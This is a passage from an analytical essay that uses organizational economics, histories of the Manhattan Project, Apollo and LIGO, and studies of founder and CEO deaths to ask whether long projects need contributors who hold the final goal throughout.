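Frequent sales make the condition much harder to meet. If the project changes hands every year, there are nine sales before the payoff, and each buyer will pay only for what the next buyer is likely to notice. If each buyer notices with the same independent probability *p*, the first owner's expected gain falls to 6.14*p*<sup>9</sup>, and she invests only if *p* is above about 0.88. A chain of short-term owners can preserve a long-term aim only if almost everything that matters stays visible at each sale.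 Good records, such as laboratory notebooks, would help because later buyers may find the same evidence convincing.

The owner may be selling little more than a name. Tadelis's *What's in a Name?* (1999) models firms whose only asset is their name, which sums up their past performance. It shows that names will trade at a price if customers can't observe changes of ownership. His *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (2001) finds that the price of a name rises after a success and falls after a failure, which gives an owner something to lose. But these are models of adverse selection, so they cover which sort of owner, good or bad, ends up with which name, and not how hard owners work. The 1999 paper also shows that no equilibrium exists in which only good owners buy good names, so a buyer can acquire a reputation without being able to live up to it.

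People who work hard to build a reputation normally lose that incentive as retirement approaches. In *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism* (2001), Tadelis found that when they can sell the reputation, old owners have as much reason to work as young ones. But in the economies that the economist Dragan Filipovich modeled in 2000, where buyers are imperfectly informed, trade in names did not improve the quality of what people sold and could make it worse.

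The drug company's share price can therefore support its ten-year aim only by rewarding work that buyers can judge. Shareholders who plan to sell in December will pay for a trial whose results buyers can read. They have less reason to pay for six months of checking whether the protein causes the disease if nobody outside the company can tell how carefully it checked.

### Decisions that no contract covers

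So far the next step has been known, and the problem has been getting someone to take it. Long projects also bring surprises, and as Soares argued, no plan can list a response to every one. Grossman and Hart (1986) built a theory of the firm on this limit in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*.

Grossman and Hart divide the rights over an asset into two kinds. Specific rights are those a contract lists, and residual rights cover everything it leaves out. They define ownership as holding the residual rights. In their simplest example, a publisher contracts with a printer for a certain number of copies of a book. The book sells well and the publisher wants more, but the contract doesn't mention a second printing. Whoever owns the press decides whether to print more.

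In a second example, a power plant stands next to a coal mine and burns its coal. Coal can have too many impurities for the two firms to deal with each one in advance, and ash later turns out to be the problem. If the plant owns the mine, it can order coal from a deposit with less ash, while a mine that owns the plant can have the boiler modified to burn the coal it already digs.

Their model has two dates. At the first, the two managers agree on who owns what, and then each makes investments that no contract can specify. At the second, after the surprise, somebody must decide how to use the assets. The managers can bargain over this decision, and they always reach the choice that is best for the two of them together. Ownership matters because it determines what would happen if the talks failed, and therefore how much each manager gets from the deal.

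To illustrate the coal example with invented numbers, the plant's manager can spend 3 on adapting the boiler to this mine's coal, which will be worth 5 to him if the coal is clean and nothing if it is full of ash. If the mine's manager controls the mine and would deliver ashy coal without an agreement, the adaptation adds 5 to what the two can gain by agreeing. Grossman and Hart assume an equal split, so the plant's manager gets 2.5. He won't spend 3 for that, even though the two firms together would gain 2. If the plant owned the mine, he could order clean coal and keep the whole 5, so he would make the investment.

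Giving one owner control of everything can also discourage investment, because the mine's manager has less reason to invest if somebody else can later direct the mine in a way that destroys the investment's value. Grossman and Hart conclude that when only one side's benefits depend much on a decision, that side should control it. When both sides' benefits depend on it, every arrangement distorts somebody's investment, and the best arrangement is the one that does the least damage.

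The theory establishes that someone must have the right to decide what the contract leaves open, but it requires much less of that person than the middle reading does. In the model, the owner makes the decision and collects the benefit at the second date, so someone who bought the press the day before would make the same choice about the second printing as someone who had owned it for ten years. The right can also belong to a group whose members change. Grossman and Hart note that a corporation's shareholders hold control together and delegate it to a board. Shareholders can sell at any time without leaving a gap in control.

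The plant's manager adapts the boiler only because he expects to benefit later, so he has to look ahead at the earlier date, even if the person who makes the later decision does not. The equivalent in a ten-year program could be building a flexible manufacturing process in year two, before anyone knows which compound it will have to make. Whoever builds it must expect either to be there for the reward or to sell the process.

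Two of the model's assumptions also favor short-term decision-makers more than conditions in a laboratory would. The model assumes that once the surprise has happened, both managers see what matters and have the same information. It also assumes that choosing takes no special skill, so an owner can have any of several subordinates carry out the choice. These assumptions are reasonable for reprinting a book. But when the rat study finds liver damage, the company may not know for years whether the dose, the compound or the choice of protein was at fault, and even a good guess takes a great deal of skill.

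Suppose the company hires a research director in year six to deal with the damage and pays her a bonus at the end of that year. If a panel of toxicologists can then judge whether she chose well, authority and the bonus are enough. If nobody can judge until the final trial in year ten, the bonus rewards whatever looks good at the end of year six, and she may do best by choosing a reassuring explanation. The company could delay the bonus until year ten, but that would give her a reason to want the drug to succeed. She would then be a persistent goal-holder for the rest of the program, even if she cared only about money.

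### Who values the later result

In all of these theories, an organization can get good work from people who do not share its long-run aim, so none of them requires the strong reading. They differ less than they seem to on the middle reading, because each assumes that someone values what comes later. The important differences are in who that is and when they have to appear.

In Simon's hierarchy, whoever sets the constraints at the top holds the goal. That person could write them in year one and leave, provided they never need rewriting. Crémer's workers value the benefits they will receive in the rest of their careers, which may end long before the project does. The resale example requires even less, since every owner for the first nine years may care only about the next sale. Someone must want the payoff itself, but that can be a buyer who first hears of the project in year nine. The middle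 reading is false in that example, because a project can have a future customer without anyone holding its goal today.

In *Markets, Bureaucracies and Clans*, Ouchi (1980) shared Simon's suspicion that the members of an organization rarely have a common understanding of its goals, but he thought that how much this matters depends on how well others can measure their performance. When performance is easy to measure, as when each buyer of an asset can see what the last owner did with it, a market can pay people for results even if they want entirely different things. When it is harder to measure, an organization can get by with rules and supervisors. When almost nobody can tell good work from bad, Ouchi expected the best arrangement to be a "clan," whose members have learned over a long time to want the same things.

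Among these theories, Ouchi's clan comes closest to the strong reading, but it applies only to work that others can't check. The middle reading also depends on whether others can check the work. A company can write down a purity limit, and a buyer can read a trial report, so neither requires a founder who has cared about the goal for ten years. But nobody can specify in advance what to do when the science changes, or quickly check whether the resulting decision was right. A supervisor who trains an AI by approving one step at a time would face the same difficulty. In theory, a program with many decisions of this kind has good reason to keep someone who wants the final result, but these theories don't show how many such decisions a real program has.

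## Case histories: the Manhattan Project, Apollo and LIGO

Historians have closely studied three American projects that give some idea of how often a long program needs a judgment that nobody can write down in advance or check soon afterward. The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs in about three years. Apollo landed people on the Moon eight years after President Kennedy proposed it. LIGO, a pair of detectors for gravitational waves (ripples in space), recorded its first wave 43 years after the physicist Rainer Weiss wrote up the basic design. In each project, most of the staff joined late, left early or knew only part of the plan, but a few people wanted the result for years.

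### Half a million workers and one general

In June 1942 the US Army put Colonel Marshall in charge of building the bomb, according to the Nuclear Museum. General Leslie Groves replaced him in September and stayed until the end of 1946, when he oversaw the program's transfer to a civilian agency (described in the Department of Energy's *Leslie R. Groves*). Groves controlled the project's pace, priorities and direction. Under his policy of "compartmentalization," workers learned only what their own jobs required and could discuss those jobs only with designated supervisors, according to the Nuclear Museum.

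Few of the workers stayed long. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, used a once-secret Army personnel report to show that the project's workforce peaked at 125,310 in 1944. By the end of 1946, its contractors had made about 610,000 hires, though some people may have been counted twice, and more than 560,000 of those jobs had ended. Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people worked on the bombs before the war ended.

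Turnover was highest among construction workers. At Hanford, the site in Washington State that made plutonium, an average of 20% left each month. If every worker had been equally likely to leave, only about 7% would have remained after a year. In the plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which enriched uranium, the monthly rate among operating staff was 6.6%, which would leave about 44% after a year. These percentages are only a rough guide, because many of the workers who lasted a month probably lasted much longer. According to the Manhattan District's official history, managers tried to reduce turnover by interviewing people who were leaving, appealing to workers' patriotism, and refusing early leavers the certificate they needed to get another job within sixty days. At Hanford, turnover fell substantially after pay and recreation improved, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

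Carpenters are fairly easy to replace, and few people would call them main contributors, so these figures are weak evidence against the strong reading. A better test is the women at Oak Ridge's Y-12 plant who ran the calutrons, machines that used magnets to separate the explosive form of uranium from the common form. Only people with doctorates ran the machines at Berkeley, where scientists had developed them, but the operators at Oak Ridge were mostly young women, many just out of high school. According to a history published by Y-12, their supervisors told them that they were making some sort of catalyst that would be important in the war.

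The plant's managers once set up a contest between these operators and scientists from Berkeley, and the operators won easily. Y-12's *Bob Ellingson remembers*, which draws on the memories of a man who trained the operators, says the women won because they left the controls alone until a meter reached an upper or lower limit. The scientists kept adjusting the controls in search of the highest reading and never let the machine settle. Lantero (2018), in *Five Fast Facts About the "Calutron Girls"*, adds that the scientists wanted to work out what had gone wrong, whereas the operators called a supervisor. Neither account gives output figures, and both come from organizations that ran or inherited the plant, but the explanation is plausible. When a meter shows whether the work is going well, an operator doesn't need to know the work's purpose, and curiosity may even make the operator less effective.

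The operators knew that their work was supposed to help win the war, an aim they shared with Groves, but they did not know the more specific goal of building a bomb. Some skilled staff did not know it either. Albright, in *Prof. Albright's memoir of the Manhattan Project*, recalls that when his supervisor at a DuPont laboratory picked up a piece of metal and told him it was uranium, he realized at once that the project concerned atomic energy. Nobody there told him that the aim was a bomb, and he guessed that the energy would be used in equipment such as tanks and boats. Phil Gardner traveled more than 100,000 miles to recruit workers for a project that nobody had explained to him (*Phil Gardner's Interview*, Nuclear Museum).

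### When the rules missed something

Compartmentalization also created a serious danger. In *Los Alamos From Below*, a talk about his years as a young physicist at the laboratory that designed the bombs, Feynman says that his colleague Emilio Segrè visited Oak Ridge to sort out some faulty measurements. Segrè saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium solution and learned that they planned to handle the purified uranium the same way. The Army knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb needed and had concluded that the plant would never hold that much. But water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons can start a deadly reaction in a small fraction of that amount.

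Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, sent Feynman to Oak Ridge with limits on how much material could safely sit together. An officer asked Feynman to give the engineers the rules without the physics. He replied that people could not follow the rules unless they understood them, and a colonel agreed after five minutes. The engineers then set up groups to make their own calculations and began redesigning the plant. The written instructions had left out a danger that nobody on the site could see. Two visitors supplied the missing knowledge of how the parts fitted together, and neither needed to stay at Oak Ridge or care about the plant for years.

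A larger surprise came in the summer of 1944. The laboratory had planned a bomb that would fire one piece of plutonium into another, but measurements by Segrè's group showed that the chain reaction would begin too early and spoil the explosion (Lewis, 2021, *Trinity by the Numbers*). The project expected to have enough uranium for only one bomb by the following summer, but enough plutonium for several. Its leaders therefore turned to implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. Seth Neddermeyer had been running small experiments on this idea since the laboratory's first year.

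This is close to the hypothetical drug company's discovery of liver damage in year six. No plan from 1942 could have specified the response, and the people who chose it wanted a working bomb more than they wanted any particular design. That fits the middle reading, but the case doesn't test it, because Groves and Oppenheimer were there throughout. The one change at the very top, when Harry Truman became president after Roosevelt's death in April 1945, made little difference. Groves said in an interview at Manhattan Project Voices that, as far as he knew, Truman had known nothing about the project before becoming president. The first test explosion took place three months later.

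The project also outlasted its original reason. Feynman joined because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and he later told the BBC that it had not occurred to him to reconsider. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944 after learning that Germany had given up on a bomb, but nearly everyone else kept working without asking whether their original reason still held.

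### Telling a computing group what its numbers meant

Feynman's best-known story from Los Alamos seems to support telling everyone the goal. Young soldiers ran IBM punched-card machines that calculated how an implosion would unfold. The Army had picked them for their technical ability and told them nothing about the work, and they finished three problems in nine months. Feynman got permission to explain what the calculations were for. The soldiers became excited, worked nights without supervision, invented better methods, and finished nine problems in the next three months.

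The records suggest that output rose a little more than threefold, rather than the ninefold those figures imply. Lewis reports that the group had finished eight problems by the end of 1944, or about 0.9 a month after the machines arrived in April. Archer (2021), in *The Los Alamos Computing Facility During the Manhattan Project*, counts twelve problems between April and July 1945, or three a month.

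Other things changed at about the same time. Faster multiplying machines came into use in November 1944. In January 1945 Feynman took over supervising the calculations from Stanley Frankel, who, by Feynman's account, had been so absorbed in playing with the machines that he stopped managing anyone. Much of the gain came from running two or three problems at once, on differently colored cards, so that no machine sat idle. Lewis attributes that idea to the soldiers, but a Department of Energy page attributes it to Feynman. If it was Feynman's, the speedup is weaker evidence that knowing the purpose helped the soldiers work better.

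The timing can't show what caused the jump in output either. Archer thinks Feynman probably gave his talk in April 1945, because the group had finished nothing in March. If so, neither the new machines nor the new supervisor had been enough. But Archer appears to infer the date partly from the jump, so the date can't also be evidence of its cause.

Even if the talk did help, it gave the soldiers a reason to work hard and also explained what the numbers meant, for instance that a higher pressure meant a bigger explosion. One of their best ideas depended on understanding the calculation. They noticed that an error on one card spread only to its neighbors, so they could rerun a small set of cards around the mistake while the full set kept going. A person or an AI system could use that kind of information without caring whether the bomb worked.

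The roughly 25 people, mostly women, who did calculations by hand upstairs are a loose comparison group. Lewis found that nobody gave them a similar talk. They still served the whole laboratory throughout the war, and they took over from the IBM machines at the hardest points of the implosion problem, where the shock wave crossed from one material to another. They might have been faster if they had known the purpose, but the laboratory got essential work from them without telling them what it was for.

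### Apollo after Kennedy

In May 1961 Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and bringing him home before the decade ended. He died in November 1963, when less than a third of the time between that request and the landing had passed. He may not have held the goal firmly. In a taped meeting in November 1962, he told James Webb, the head of NASA, "I'm not that interested in space," and said that beating the Soviet Union was what mattered. In September 1963 he proposed at the United Nations that the two countries go to the Moon together. His successor, Lyndon Johnson, had supported the program from the beginning and kept the deadline.

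At Apollo's peak, contractors employed more than nine in ten of its workers. Roger Launius, then NASA's chief historian, reported in *Apollo: A Retrospective Analysis* (1994) that contractors' staff grew from 36,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965, while NASA's own grew from 10,000 to 36,000 by 1966. By the landing in July 1969, the total workforce had fallen to roughly half its peak, so well over 100,000 people had finished their part and left before anyone knew whether the program would succeed.

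Senior managers changed too. Brainerd Holmes, who ran human spaceflight at headquarters, left in 1963 after quarreling with Webb over money to speed up the program. Joseph Shea managed the Apollo spacecraft until 1967, when NASA reassigned him after a launch-pad fire killed three astronauts. Webb resigned in October 1968, days before the first crewed Apollo flight.

The case of George Mueller, who replaced Holmes, is the most useful of these for the middle reading. Soon after he arrived, Mueller asked two experienced engineers for a frank assessment of the schedule. They put the chance of landing before 1970 at about one in ten, according to Charles Murray and Catherine Bly Cox's *Apollo: The Race to the Moon* (1989). Mueller kept the deadline but changed the test plan. Wernher von Braun's rocket team in Alabama had meant to test the Saturn V one stage at a time, with dummy stages on top.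 Mueller ordered them to fly the complete rocket on its first launch. Von Braun's engineers thought this was reckless, but the launch succeeded in November 1967, and von Braun later wrote that the landing could not have happened as early as 1969 without Mueller's decision.

So a newcomer took a goal from a public deadline and pursued it at least as hard as the people already there. Someone had to hold the goal in 1963, but not necessarily the same person as in 1961. Throughout Apollo, though, at least one important person held the goal. Von Braun ran the rocket center from before Kennedy's speech until after the landing, and Robert Gilruth directed the Houston center responsible for the spacecraft and crews. George Low had led a NASA study of a lunar landing months before Kennedy announced one. He took over the spacecraft after the fire, and in August 1968, with the lander running late, he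 suggested sending the next crew around the Moon without it.

Drexler's statement that no unified agent controlled the whole is right about most of the work on Apollo, which was widely distributed. It is less accurate about the few decisions on which the deadline depended, where control was quite concentrated. One manager in Washington overruled the country's leading rocket engineers on how to test their own rocket because he was comparing the whole schedule with the deadline.

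### The engineer who went over everyone's head

The plan for reaching the Moon came from much lower in the organization. In 1961 most NASA planners favored either flying one enormous rocket straight to the surface or using several launches to assemble a ship in Earth orbit. John Houbolt, an engineer at NASA's Langley center in Virginia, argued for a third method, lunar-orbit rendezvous. The main ship would stay in orbit around the Moon while a small lander took two astronauts down and back. Because the fuel and heat shield for the trip home never had to land on the Moon, the mission could go up on a single Saturn V.

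Houbolt pushed the idea harder than anyone else, though he had not invented it. James Hansen's NASA history *Enchanted Rendezvous* (1995) says Houbolt presented it to one committee after another and met indifference or hostility. One senior engineer told a meeting that Houbolt's figures were false, and his early estimates of the lander's weight were in fact far too low. In November 1961 he went around several layers of management and wrote directly to Robert Seamans, NASA's third-ranking official. "Do we want to go to the moon or not?" he asked. Seamans had the idea studied seriously. The Houston center came to favor it, von Braun endorsed it in June 1962, and NASA announced the decision in July.

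Houbolt left NASA the following year. He was a main contributor, since the lander and the rest of the mission followed from the method he had championed. But he spent about three years on it and was working for a private company long before the lander flew. His case counts against the strong reading if that reading requires main contributors to stay with the goal for the whole project.

Houbolt's case is less encouraging for anyone who wants contributors with no interest in the outcome. His job did not include choosing NASA's route to the Moon, and somebody who wanted only his supervisor's approval would probably have stopped after the first hostile meeting. Houbolt wrote the letter because he cared whether the landing happened, even though he was not there for most of the work. An organization could try to get the same benefit by rewarding people for reporting flaws in the overall plan,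 but Apollo's managers had no working procedure for this and depended on Houbolt's persistence and on a senior official reading his letter.

### LIGO's four decades

Weiss began thinking about a gravitational-wave detector in the late 1960s, while teaching a relativity course at MIT. In a 1972 report he described an instrument that would split a laser beam, send the halves down two long arms at right angles, and compare them when they returned. A passing wave would stretch one arm and squeeze the other by far less than the width of an atomic nucleus. The report listed the main sources of noise that could hide such a small change and estimated the size of each. It gave the field a written goal, but no one could build the detector with the technology of the time.

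Weiss held the goal throughout. He was 82 when the detectors in Washington State and Louisiana picked up the collision of two black holes in September 2015. Kip Thorne, a theorist at Caltech, had joined him in the 1970s. A third long-term supporter, Richard Isaacson, worked inside the government. He had written his doctoral thesis on gravitational waves, and in 1973 he joined the National Science Foundation (NSF), which became the project's sponsor. For nearly three decades he found money for prototypes, arranged reviews, and defended the project to superiors and to astronomers who feared for their own budgets. He retired in the early 2000s, more than ten years before the detection.

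Isaacson's work at the NSF shows how a funding agency can hold a long-term goal on yearly budgets. Each grant had its own reviewers and tests, so on paper the agency was funding a series of short projects. To keep funding them, it needed someone who remembered what they were for. By the time Isaacson left, LIGO had two observatories and a large organization to run them, and others at the agency could take over from him.

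LIGO's worst period came while all its founders were still committed. From 1984 Weiss, Thorne and Ronald Drever, an experimenter at Caltech, ran the project as a committee of three. They had to agree on every major choice, and Weiss and Drever often couldn't. In 1986 a review panel told the NSF that the project needed a single director. Rochus Vogt, a former provost of Caltech, took the job in 1987, united the two universities' efforts, and won approval for construction. But he and Drever fell out so badly that Drever had to leave in 1992, and Vogt resisted the formal management that the NSF expected of a project costing hundreds of millions of dollars. By the end of 1993, NSF officials had lost confidence in him.

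Barry Barish replaced Vogt in 1994. He was a particle physicist who had not worked on gravitational waves, and he was available partly because Congress had just canceled the Superconducting Super Collider, for which he had been helping to plan a detector. He hired experienced managers and engineers from that project, drew up a new budget and schedule, and persuaded the NSF to pay for it. He planned the observatory in two stages. The first detectors would prove the technology and might, with luck, detect gravitational waves. Better detectors would then go into the same buildings and vacuum tubes. In 1997 he opened the science to outside groups through a collaboration that eventually had more than a thousand members.

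The first detectors ran from 2002 to 2010 and detected no gravitational waves. This was a disappointment but not a crisis, because the plan had always included a second stage. Barish had left as director by then, and two directors followed him before the upgraded detectors recorded a wave. Marco Drago, a postdoc in Germany, was the first person to notice it. He saw an automatic alert and at first wondered whether colleagues had planted a test signal.

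LIGO is the best of the three cases for the view that somebody has to hold the goal for decades, because for many years no market, deadline or enemy would have kept the work alive. It also shows that holding the goal isn't enough. Three people who badly wanted to detect gravitational waves could not agree on how to build a detector, and it was built under Barish, who had only just adopted the aim. He succeeded because he was skilled at organizing large projects, so his success is weak evidence about how long a leader must have wanted the result.

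### An experiment that can wait in a freezer

Some long projects have far fewer surprises. In February 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* bacteria from nearly identical ancestors to see how they would evolve. Each day, someone in his laboratory moved one hundredth of each culture into fresh liquid. The bacteria then multiplied a hundredfold before the food ran out, which takes log<sub>2</sub>(100), or about 6.6, generations. At that rate, 75,000 generations take more than 11,000 daily transfers, or about 31 years. Successive students, postdocs and technicians made the transfers, and few of them stayed for more than a small part of the experiment.

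The laboratory also froze samples every 500 generations that could be revived later, so the experiment tolerated interruptions well. Lenski moved it from California to Michigan in the early 1990s. When the pandemic closed his laboratory in March 2020, the staff froze the populations and later restarted them. In 2022 he passed the experiment to Jeffrey Barrick, a former postdoc of his, at the University of Texas at Austin. Neither the pause nor the handover required anyone to reconstruct Lenski's thinking.

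For the daily work, a protocol and a freezer could do nearly everything that the middle reading assigns to a person. Judgment mattered when something odd happened. In January 2003, a flask turned unusually cloudy. The obvious explanation was contamination, and a worker who cared only about following the protocol could have simply restarted from a frozen sample. The laboratory investigated and found that the bacteria had evolved the ability to feed on citrate, a chemical in the liquid that *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. This became the experiment's most famous result. Someone also had to keep paying for the transfers and find a successor who wanted to continue them, and for 34 years that person was Lenski.

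### The projects without histories

The Manhattan Project, Apollo and LIGO attracted historians because they succeeded. Most large projects do much worse. Bent Flyvbjerg, an Oxford scholar of project planning, has collected results for more than 16,000 projects, from dams to Olympic Games. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), he and the journalist Dan Gardner report that 47.9% finished on budget or better, 8.5% also met their schedule, and 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits.

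Flyvbjerg had made a rougher estimate in 2014 for "megaprojects," those that cost a billion dollars or more. If about one in ten meets each of the three targets, and the targets are independent, one in a thousand meets all three. If the true rate for each target is twice as high, eight in a thousand do. The targets are surely not independent, since a late project usually costs more, so the real share is probably higher than these estimates, though it would still be small.

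By this standard, even the famous cases are not clear successes. Apollo met its deadline but cost about $25 billion, compared with Webb's 1961 estimate of about $20 billion. LIGO's first detectors ran for years without detecting gravitational waves. Historians chose these projects for what they eventually achieved, and a project can achieve something extraordinary after missing most of its targets.

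Three such cases can establish little about persistence, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 800 of every 1,000 large projects have a determined champion who stays throughout, but that champions make no difference and 0.5% of projects succeed with or without one. Five of the 1,000 will succeed, and on average four of those will have a champion. If historians pick three successes at random, the chance that all three have a champion is 0.8<sup>3</sup>, or about 51%.

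Now suppose that having a champion raises a project's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.6%. About 96% of successes will then have a champion, and the chance that all three of our cases do is about 88%. That is only about 1.7 times the chance if champions make no difference. To learn more, we would need to know how many failed projects also had champions, and histories of successes don't include that number. Writers also like stories about determined individuals, which weakens the evidence further.

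Champions who failed are easy to find, and Joseph Weber is one. He built the first gravitational-wave detectors, large aluminum bars that he expected to ring when a wave passed. In 1969 he announced that they had. Other groups built similar bars and found nothing, and by the late 1970s hardly anyone believed him. Weber kept running his detectors and defending his results until he died in 2000. He pursued the same goal as Weiss for at least as long as most of LIGO's leaders did, but he also stayed with the wrong instrument. If LIGO had failed, people might now describe Weiss's persistence the way they describe Weber's.

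A project's success can also be the reason its leaders stayed. A project that Congress cancels in year three can't have had a leader who stayed for ten years, so long-serving leaders will be more common among projects that survived, whatever the leaders contributed. Capable people also tend to look for other jobs when a project is going badly.

Selection weakens the evidence against the strong reading much less, because a clear exception counts however it was found. Houbolt is a good candidate for such an exception, and so are the Los Alamos hand computers, if they count as main contributors. The middle reading is harder to test with famous projects, because someone wanted the result at every stage of all three. A better test would compare many projects, including failures, in which the person who held the goal left or died for reasons unrelated to how the work was going.

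## Firms that lose a founder or chief executive

Economists have made comparisons of this kind with firms. Tax and payroll records cover thousands of businesses, including those that closed, and in a group that large some founders and chief executives die. Economists can treat these deaths as natural experiments, which stand in for random assignment, because the date of a death usually has little to do with how the business was doing.

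The findings seem to conflict. Young firms whose founder dies tend to suffer badly for years. But startups whose investors replace a founder appear to benefit, and large companies perform about as well on average after a chief executive dies suddenly as they did before.

### Founders' deaths in Norway

Becker and Hvide (2022), in *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance*, studied the deaths of nearly 1,500 Norwegian entrepreneurs. In small startups, a death mainly made the firm more likely to close. In larger ones, it mainly reduced growth, and sales were about 60% lower on average. Monash Business School's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?* adds that the sample covered 73,000 firms founded between 1999 and 2015, and that the study defined an entrepreneur as anyone who owned at least 10% of a firm when it started.

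In *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?*, an earlier version of the work, Becker and Hvide (2015) describe the method in detail. They used 16,127 firms that each started with a majority owner, 205 of whom died by the end of 2010. They matched each of those 205 firms with a similar one, founded in the same year, whose owner lived. They then used difference-in-differences to compare how much the two groups changed after the deaths, so that anything affecting both equally, such as a recession, canceled out.

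The firms that lost their founder were about 16 percentage points less likely to be active afterward. Their employment was about 18% lower and their sales about 51% lower. About 20% of them went bankrupt before 2010, compared with 10% of the matched firms. The gaps in survival and sales were about as large three to five years after the death as in the first two years, which is evidence that temporary disruption from the sudden change was not the main cause of the harm.

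Closures alone could produce a figure like the 51% drop in sales that Becker and Hvide report, so it does not mean that a typical firm lost half its customers. They counted closed firms as having zero sales and averaged on a logarithmic scale, after adding 10 to every firm's sales because zero has no logarithm. Suppose every firm starts with sales of 1,000. A closure then counts as a fall of ln(1,010/10), or about 4.6. If deaths cause 16 extra closures per 100 firms and do no other harm, the average fall is about 0.74, which converts to a drop of 52%. The 2022 result for larger startups is better evidence that firms also shrink without closing.

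Most of these firms were also very different from a ten-year drug program. The median firm had three employees in its first year, and a three-person plumbing business may close simply because the plumber has died. But the effects were also substantial in firms with five to eight employees, although not in the largest fifth of firms. They seemed stronger where the work was more specialized. A founder's death lowered survival by 18 percentage points in industries whose founders had less education than the median and by about 40 points in other industries, but this difference was only marginally significant.

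### An earlier study that found almost nothing

Hvide circulated a pilot study titled "Are founders non-substitutable?" According to Lien (2008), in *Dead Founders*, it found that losing a founder had an almost unnoticeable effect on all the usual measures of performance. Lien concluded that founders matter because they discover opportunities and start firms, and that others can usually take over from them as managers. The later papers, which Hvide wrote with a coauthor, reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

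Part of the explanation may be that the pilot, by Lien's account, included the deaths of any member of the founding team. In the 2015 paper, the deaths of 346 minority owners had small effects or none, and according to a University of Warwick summary of the project, losing a half-owner had about half the effect of losing a majority owner. Including people with small stakes would so have diluted the pilot's result. This can't be the whole explanation, because the 2022 study also included people with small stakes and still found large effects.

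How closed firms are counted may matter more. Suppose two firms sell 100 a year and two sell 300, so the average is 200. All four founders die. The two small firms close and the two large ones shrink to 200. The surviving firms still average 200, but the average falls to 100 if the closed firms count as zero. Becker and Hvide warn of this bias. Lien doesn't mention how the pilot handled closures, so this is only a possible explanation. The 2022 result deserves more weight in any case, because it is based on far more deaths than the 205 in the earlier version and measures survival directly.

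### When an early employee dies

In *Early Joiners and Startup Performance*, Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues (2023) asked whether losing someone other than a founder also does a startup lasting harm. Using US census records on startups founded between 1990 and 2015, they compared about 25,000 firms that had lost a member of their first-year team to a premature death with closely matched firms that had not. They defined founders as the three best-paid people present from the first day in a corporation, or the owner and the two best-paid employees in an unincorporated business. They called everyone else on the payroll in the first year an "early joiner."

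Losing an early joiner lowered employment by 8% and revenue by 12%, and the gap remained ten years later. Losing a founder was worse overall, mainly because the firm was much more likely to close soon afterward, but the effect on employment was about the same size and lasted about as long. The death of someone hired in the second year caused only a dip that disappeared within two or three years.

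Choi and colleagues attribute the lasting losses to "organization capital," a firm's own routines, business practices and unwritten knowledge, which people develop early and carry in their heads. Contacts probably matter too. NBER's *Assessing the Importance of Key Personnel at Startup Firms* reports that losing a founding member reduced revenue 72% more in firms that sold to other businesses than in firms that sold to consumers. Firms that sell to businesses often depend on a few close customer relationships. A death had twice the effect on employment in founding teams of five or fewer as in larger teams.

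These results make the Norwegian ones harder to interpret as evidence about goals. If the death of an ordinary employee hired in a firm's first year also harms the firm for ten years, lasting damage after a founder's death does not show that the firm needed the founder's lasting commitment to a goal. Some early employees may have been as devoted to the firm as its founder, and payroll records can't identify them. But knowledge of how the business works is a simpler explanation for why the deaths of people hired a year apart affect the firm so differently.

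Becker and Hvide's 2015 paper found no statistically significant effect from the deaths of minority owners who also worked in the firm, but its sample was probably too small to detect one. Even for the 205 majority owners, the estimated effect on employment had a margin of error of plus or minus about 14 percentage points. The paper could easily have missed an 8% loss like the American one.

### Chief executives of public companies

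A public company has a board, senior managers and shareholders who can wait for results, so it should depend less on any one person. *Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2023) examined 152 sudden deaths of chief executives at US public companies between 1980 and 2012. On average, return on assets fell by 0.1 percentage points and profit margins by 0.5, and neither change was statistically significant. The average share price changed little over the four days around the announcement.

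The averages include large effects in both directions. In a tenth of cases the shares fell by at least 13%, and in another tenth they rose by at least 11%. Investors seem to have judged well. Over the next three years, the third of companies with the worst share-price reactions failed 8.5 percentage points more often than similar companies, while the third with the best reactions failed 5.7 percentage points less often.

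Founders had especially varied effects. Shares fell by 5.9% on average when a young founder died and rose by 7.0% when an old one did. These averages come from small groups, since each third of the age range has only about fifty deaths and few of those who died were founders. Still, shareholders tended to value a company more after the death of an old founder, who had often wanted it to succeed for longer than anyone else there. Jenter and colleagues suggest that founders may have more control or be harder to remove, which would magnify the effects of both good and bad leadership. Joseph Weber's loyalty to his gravitational-wave detectors may be a similar case from science.

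The public-company data suggest that many firms can replace the person who holds the goal, and that some wait too long to do it. A rise in the share price isn't evidence that a company can do without someone holding the goal throughout, because the board appoints a successor, who may want the same outcome and be better at reaching it.

### When investors replace the founder

Venture capitalists, who invest in young companies in exchange for shares, often replace founders. Ewens and Marx (2018), in *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, studied 11,929 American startups that had raised venture capital. About 15% had replaced at least one founder. Those startups did worse on average, but that comparison is misleading because investors are more likely to replace the founder of a company in trouble.

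To measure the effect of replacing a founder, Ewens and Marx used changes in the law on non-compete agreements, which stop employees from leaving to work for a competitor. Fourteen states made these agreements easier or harder to enforce. When enforcement became stricter, experienced executives had more trouble changing jobs, and startups replaced fewer founders. The researchers could then estimate the effect of replacements that depended on the law and not on how well the startup was doing.

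In one version of the analysis, in the internet appendix to *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, startups that replaced a founder were 6 percentage points less likely to go public or be sold on attractive terms. The result reversed when the researchers used only the variation in replacement that came from the law, with replacement raising the chance by 42 points. The estimate's margin of error runs from about 11 to 73 points, so the direction is more reliable than the size.

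The method also assumes that non-compete laws affect startups only through the replacement of founders. Stricter enforcement could also make it harder to hire engineers and salespeople, and if that hurt startups, the method would wrongly attribute some of the difference to replacing founders. Ewens and Marx found no clear relation between the legal changes and the number of successful sales and stock-market listings in each state, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule one out. Conti and Graham's research on prominent investors supports the main finding by a different method. They compared closely matched startups and found that replacement chief executives improved performance, especially outsiders who had run a startup before.

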